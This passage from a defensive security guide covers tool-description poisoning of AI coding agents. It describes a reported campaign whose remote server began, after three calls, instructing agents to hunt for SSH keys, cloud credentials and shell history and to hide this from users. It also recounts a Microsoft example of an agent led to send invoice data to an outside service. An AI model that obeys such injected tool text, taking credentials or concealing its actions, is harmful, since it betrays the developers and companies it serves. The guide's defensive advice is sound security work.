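*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, describes a campaign in which one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated projects in 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. Seventeen of them added a remote tool server for coding agents to the project's settings. The server, called productivity-suite, offered to format and summarise text. After a client had made three tool calls, it began returning instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and shell history, and to hide the search from the user. Four other requests pointed to a hidden local script,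 and two were submissions to directories.

When Fogel reviewed the requests, no project had merged one through GitHub, and he doesn't identify any victims. Still, this is a real attempt to attack developers with poisoned descriptions, delivered through both remote and local servers.

The developer should first ask whether she needs the server. Her agent can already format and summarise text, so she loses nothing by rejecting this one. She should treat any change to the project's server settings like a new dependency, even if it is a single web address.

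If the server does something useful, she next needs to know where it runs. If it runs locally, she should pin its version, run it in a sandbox and keep her tokens out of its environment. She should also have the code checked and read the tool list herself, because code analysers such as the one in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) don't directly address poisoned descriptions. If it runs remotely, she has no code to confine and can move to the next decision.

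She then has to consider what the agent can reach. Coding agents can normally read files and run commands, so connecting a remote server is enough to complete Willison's combination. She can prevent this by working in a container that holds the project but no personal keys. If the project needs credentials, Willison advises using ones for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft does less damage. Working this way is less convenient, and the operator may still obtain the source code. If the code is confidential, she should not connect a stranger's remote server in that session.

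Approval comes after these steps because it is weaker than any of them. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A developer who knows she will skip them should use the automated check instead and review only a few actions herself, such as publishing code or contacting a new address.

Finally, she needs protection against later changes to the tool definitions. A quick trial of productivity-suite would have shown only harmless descriptions, because it took three calls to trigger the change. Fogel advises hosts to pin the definitions at approval and ask for approval again if they change. The MCP project's security group still lists how to handle such changes as an open question, with nobody named to lead it, so she depends on what her host does. If the host does nothing, she should connect the server only for the task that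 needs it.

### A company approves a remote service

A company has more people to protect and more ways to enforce a decision. In Microsoft's invoice example, an outside service for checking bank details gained a poisoned description. The company could act at the approval step, where the team's service owner reviewed the service and approved it for production without a separate security review.

The company should first identify the data the job requires. Checking a supplier's bank details takes a name and an account number, not the last thirty unpaid invoices. If even the bank details are too sensitive for an outside provider, the NSA's advice suggests that the company run its own version of the service or go without one.

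If the company goes ahead, it vets the provider and makes someone internally responsible for the service. It also restricts any account access it grants, which limits what the operator's code can do without the agent. If the provider insists on broad access to the finance mailbox, the company should first decide whether to grant it, since poisoning would add little risk beyond that access.

Choosing a narrower agent is the next safeguard, and probably the most effective one against a poisoned description. Unlike the agent in Microsoft's example, it could have access to only the supplier record and the checking service, with only the tools it needs switched on. Analysts could no longer ask one agent about everything, and someone would have to maintain a second agent. But an instruction to collect unpaid invoices would fail because the agent couldn't access them.

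The company can then control what each call contains. In Microsoft's example, the stolen summary was sent as an additional parameter. A gateway that accepts only approved parameters would have blocked it, unless the attacker had put the summary in an approved text field. Microsoft recommends data-loss software that inspects the contents of calls, which might recognise a block of invoice records there. Microsoft's guide to tool poisoning also recommends blocking outgoing traffic to unknown domains by default, but that would not have helped here because the company had already approved the service's address.

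Human approval suits the few actions with serious consequences, such as changing a supplier's bank details or sending records outside the company. If staff who check invoices all day were asked for approval more often, they would soon approve requests without reading them.

Approval of a service should cover only one version of its tool list. When the provider changes a description, the host should keep the old list or suspend the service until someone has read the new text. The company also needs to save each version and log the arguments of every call so that investigators can compare them if a payment goes to the wrong recipient. These checks will delay legitimate updates, and a provider that revises its tools every week may not be worth using.
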